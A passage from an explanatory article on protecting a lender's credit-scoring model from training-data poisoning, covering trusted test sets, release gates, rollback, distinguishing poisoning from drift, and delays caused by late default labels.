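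Eleven decisions changed, ten of them for the worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1.2% of the time. That is good reason to investigate, but a lender that tested 50 groups every month at this threshold would get a false alarm roughly every two months. Staff could first retrain the model from a different random starting point to see whether the result persists.

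Both models can also score the current month's 6,000 applicants. This shows where the models disagree, but not which one is right, because nobody knows the applicants' outcomes yet. If the approval rate for one broker's applicants jumps from 40% to 70% from one model to the other, while the other brokers' rates barely move, someone should look at that broker's loans. This comparison can reveal a targeted change even when the trusted set contains no similar borrowers.

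The Act requires an examination for bias, and the same group comparisons can also be used to look for poisoning. Some groups are hard to define, however. Lenders seldom record ethnic origin, for example. The amended Act allows a provider to process this sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if other data would not be sufficient, and the provider must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Those conditions would make it difficult to repeat the test every month for years. Groups defined by postcode, broker or occupation are easier to monitor permanently.

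A trusted set also becomes outdated, because loans made when interest rates were low may be a poor test of a model used when rates are high. The lender can add newly checked loans each year, but it should report results on the older loans separately. If it replaces old loans with recent ones, it will have the same moving baseline that hid the slow change in the table.

### Release gates and rollback

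A release gate is a set of conditions that a new model must meet before it makes real decisions. For this lender, they might be:

1. The incoming data has passed its checks, and staff have explained every alarm.
2. On the trusted set, the new model does about as well as the current one, both overall and in each large group.
3. It also does about as well as a fixed reference model from, say, two years ago.
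4. Someone who did not build the model has reviewed the groups whose approval rates changed most.
5. The model has scored live applications in the background for a week without affecting any decision.

The third condition guards against slow decline. If a gate compares each model only with its predecessor and allows a loss of one percentage point of recall, recall can fall from 75% to 63% in a year while every release passes. Comparing each model with a fixed reference model as well prevents this. That comparison can be too strict after a recession, when it may be impossible for any model to match the reference model's earlier results, so the reference model should also score recent trusted loans.

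If the new model fails, the lender keeps using the current one, which usually costs little for a month or two. But if the economy is getting worse, the current model may be approving too many loans, and the lender may not be able to wait. For cases where a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the American guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This lender could release the new model but cap the size of the loans it approves.

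If a problem appears after release, the lender can roll back to an earlier model and its data, as in the bureau example. A rollback changes only future decisions and can't recall money already paid out. If the poison arrived slowly, last month's model will have been trained on nearly all of it, so the lender should keep older versions too, for example from three, six and twelve months ago. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but it doesn't prescribe gates like these.

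### Telling poisoning from drift

When the default rate falls in one group of borrowers, their business may have improved, or someone may have added fake loans to the training data. If the fake loans are realistic enough, the training table can look the same in both cases, and then no statistic calculated from it alone can distinguish them. Staff can learn from a drift alarm that something has changed, but they need evidence from outside the table to find out why.

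They can start by checking where the data came from. A general improvement should appear at most brokers and in other lenders' figures, whereas poisoning may come from one broker, one user account or one week. They can then check whether the borrowers exist, whether repayments came from many bank accounts or only a few, and whether the payments match the bank's own ledger. They can also retrain the model without the suspect loans and see which applicants lose approval. If most of those applicants are one broker's customers, that broker had a motive.

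None of this is conclusive. When a factory closes, defaults rise suddenly in one town and perhaps at one broker, without any dishonesty. False loans spread over many brokers, as in the lineage example, can also make poisoning look like a general change. Records that contradict independent evidence, such as a "repaid" loan with no incoming payments, are much stronger proof than an unusual pattern.

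Automatic drift detectors can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning. A common type signals drift when the model's error rate rises clearly above its earlier minimum, and some systems then retrain on the newest data. In *Adversarial concept drift detection under poisoning attacks for robust data stream mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) injected false data that imitated drift and found that existing detectors could not distinguish it from real drift. An attacker could therefore trigger the alarm to make a model adapt to false records. Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector, a neural network designed to resist corrupted records, performed better in their experiments.

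An attacker may also want to avoid triggering an alarm. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows how to construct data that changes over time without setting off commonly used detectors. For example, if a detector compares averages over 30-day windows, a pattern that repeats exactly every 30 days gives every window the same average, however much the data changes from day to day.

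Neither study tested a credit model whose labels arrive a year late, so we can't tell from their results how quickly a lender would notice an attack. Zeng and colleagues list gradual manipulation of retraining as an attack on credit and fraud models, and the reliability of monitoring signals under attack as an open problem. For now, it seems unwise to let a drift alarm start retraining before a person has looked at the new data.

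### How late labels delay detection

The lender counts a loan as defaulted if the borrower misses three payments within a year. Suppose a poisoned model approves 50 self-employed applicants a month whose true default risk is 12%, while the lender expects 4%. Staff will investigate if at least nine of the first 100 default. This would happen 86% of the time at the true risk, but only 2% of the time if the risk were 4% as expected.

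The lender approves the first 100 loans by the end of April, but the last of them completes its year at the end of the following April, so detection takes about 14 months. In that time the lender approves about 700 of these loans and retrains the model more than a dozen times. If the fixed trusted set contains enough borrowers of this kind, testing the model on it could reveal the same fault on the day of release, because their outcomes are already known.

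A missed first instalment, which the lender sees within about two months, can be an early sign that a borrower never intended to pay. But a patient fraudster can pay several instalments first, as the creators of synthetic identities do, and an honest borrower may miss one because of a bank error. Early missed payments are therefore better used as a reason to review a broker than as training labels.

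False labels can also arrive sooner than true ones. If the lender marks a loan "repaid" as soon as the borrower clears the debt, an attacker can take out a small loan, repay it within weeks and add a favourable record to the next training set. The defaults that would contradict that record take at least three months to appear. The lender can prevent this by keeping every loan out of training until its full year has passed, even if the borrower repays early. This delay also slows the model's response to a sudden recession, so the lender may have to tighten its lending limits itself.
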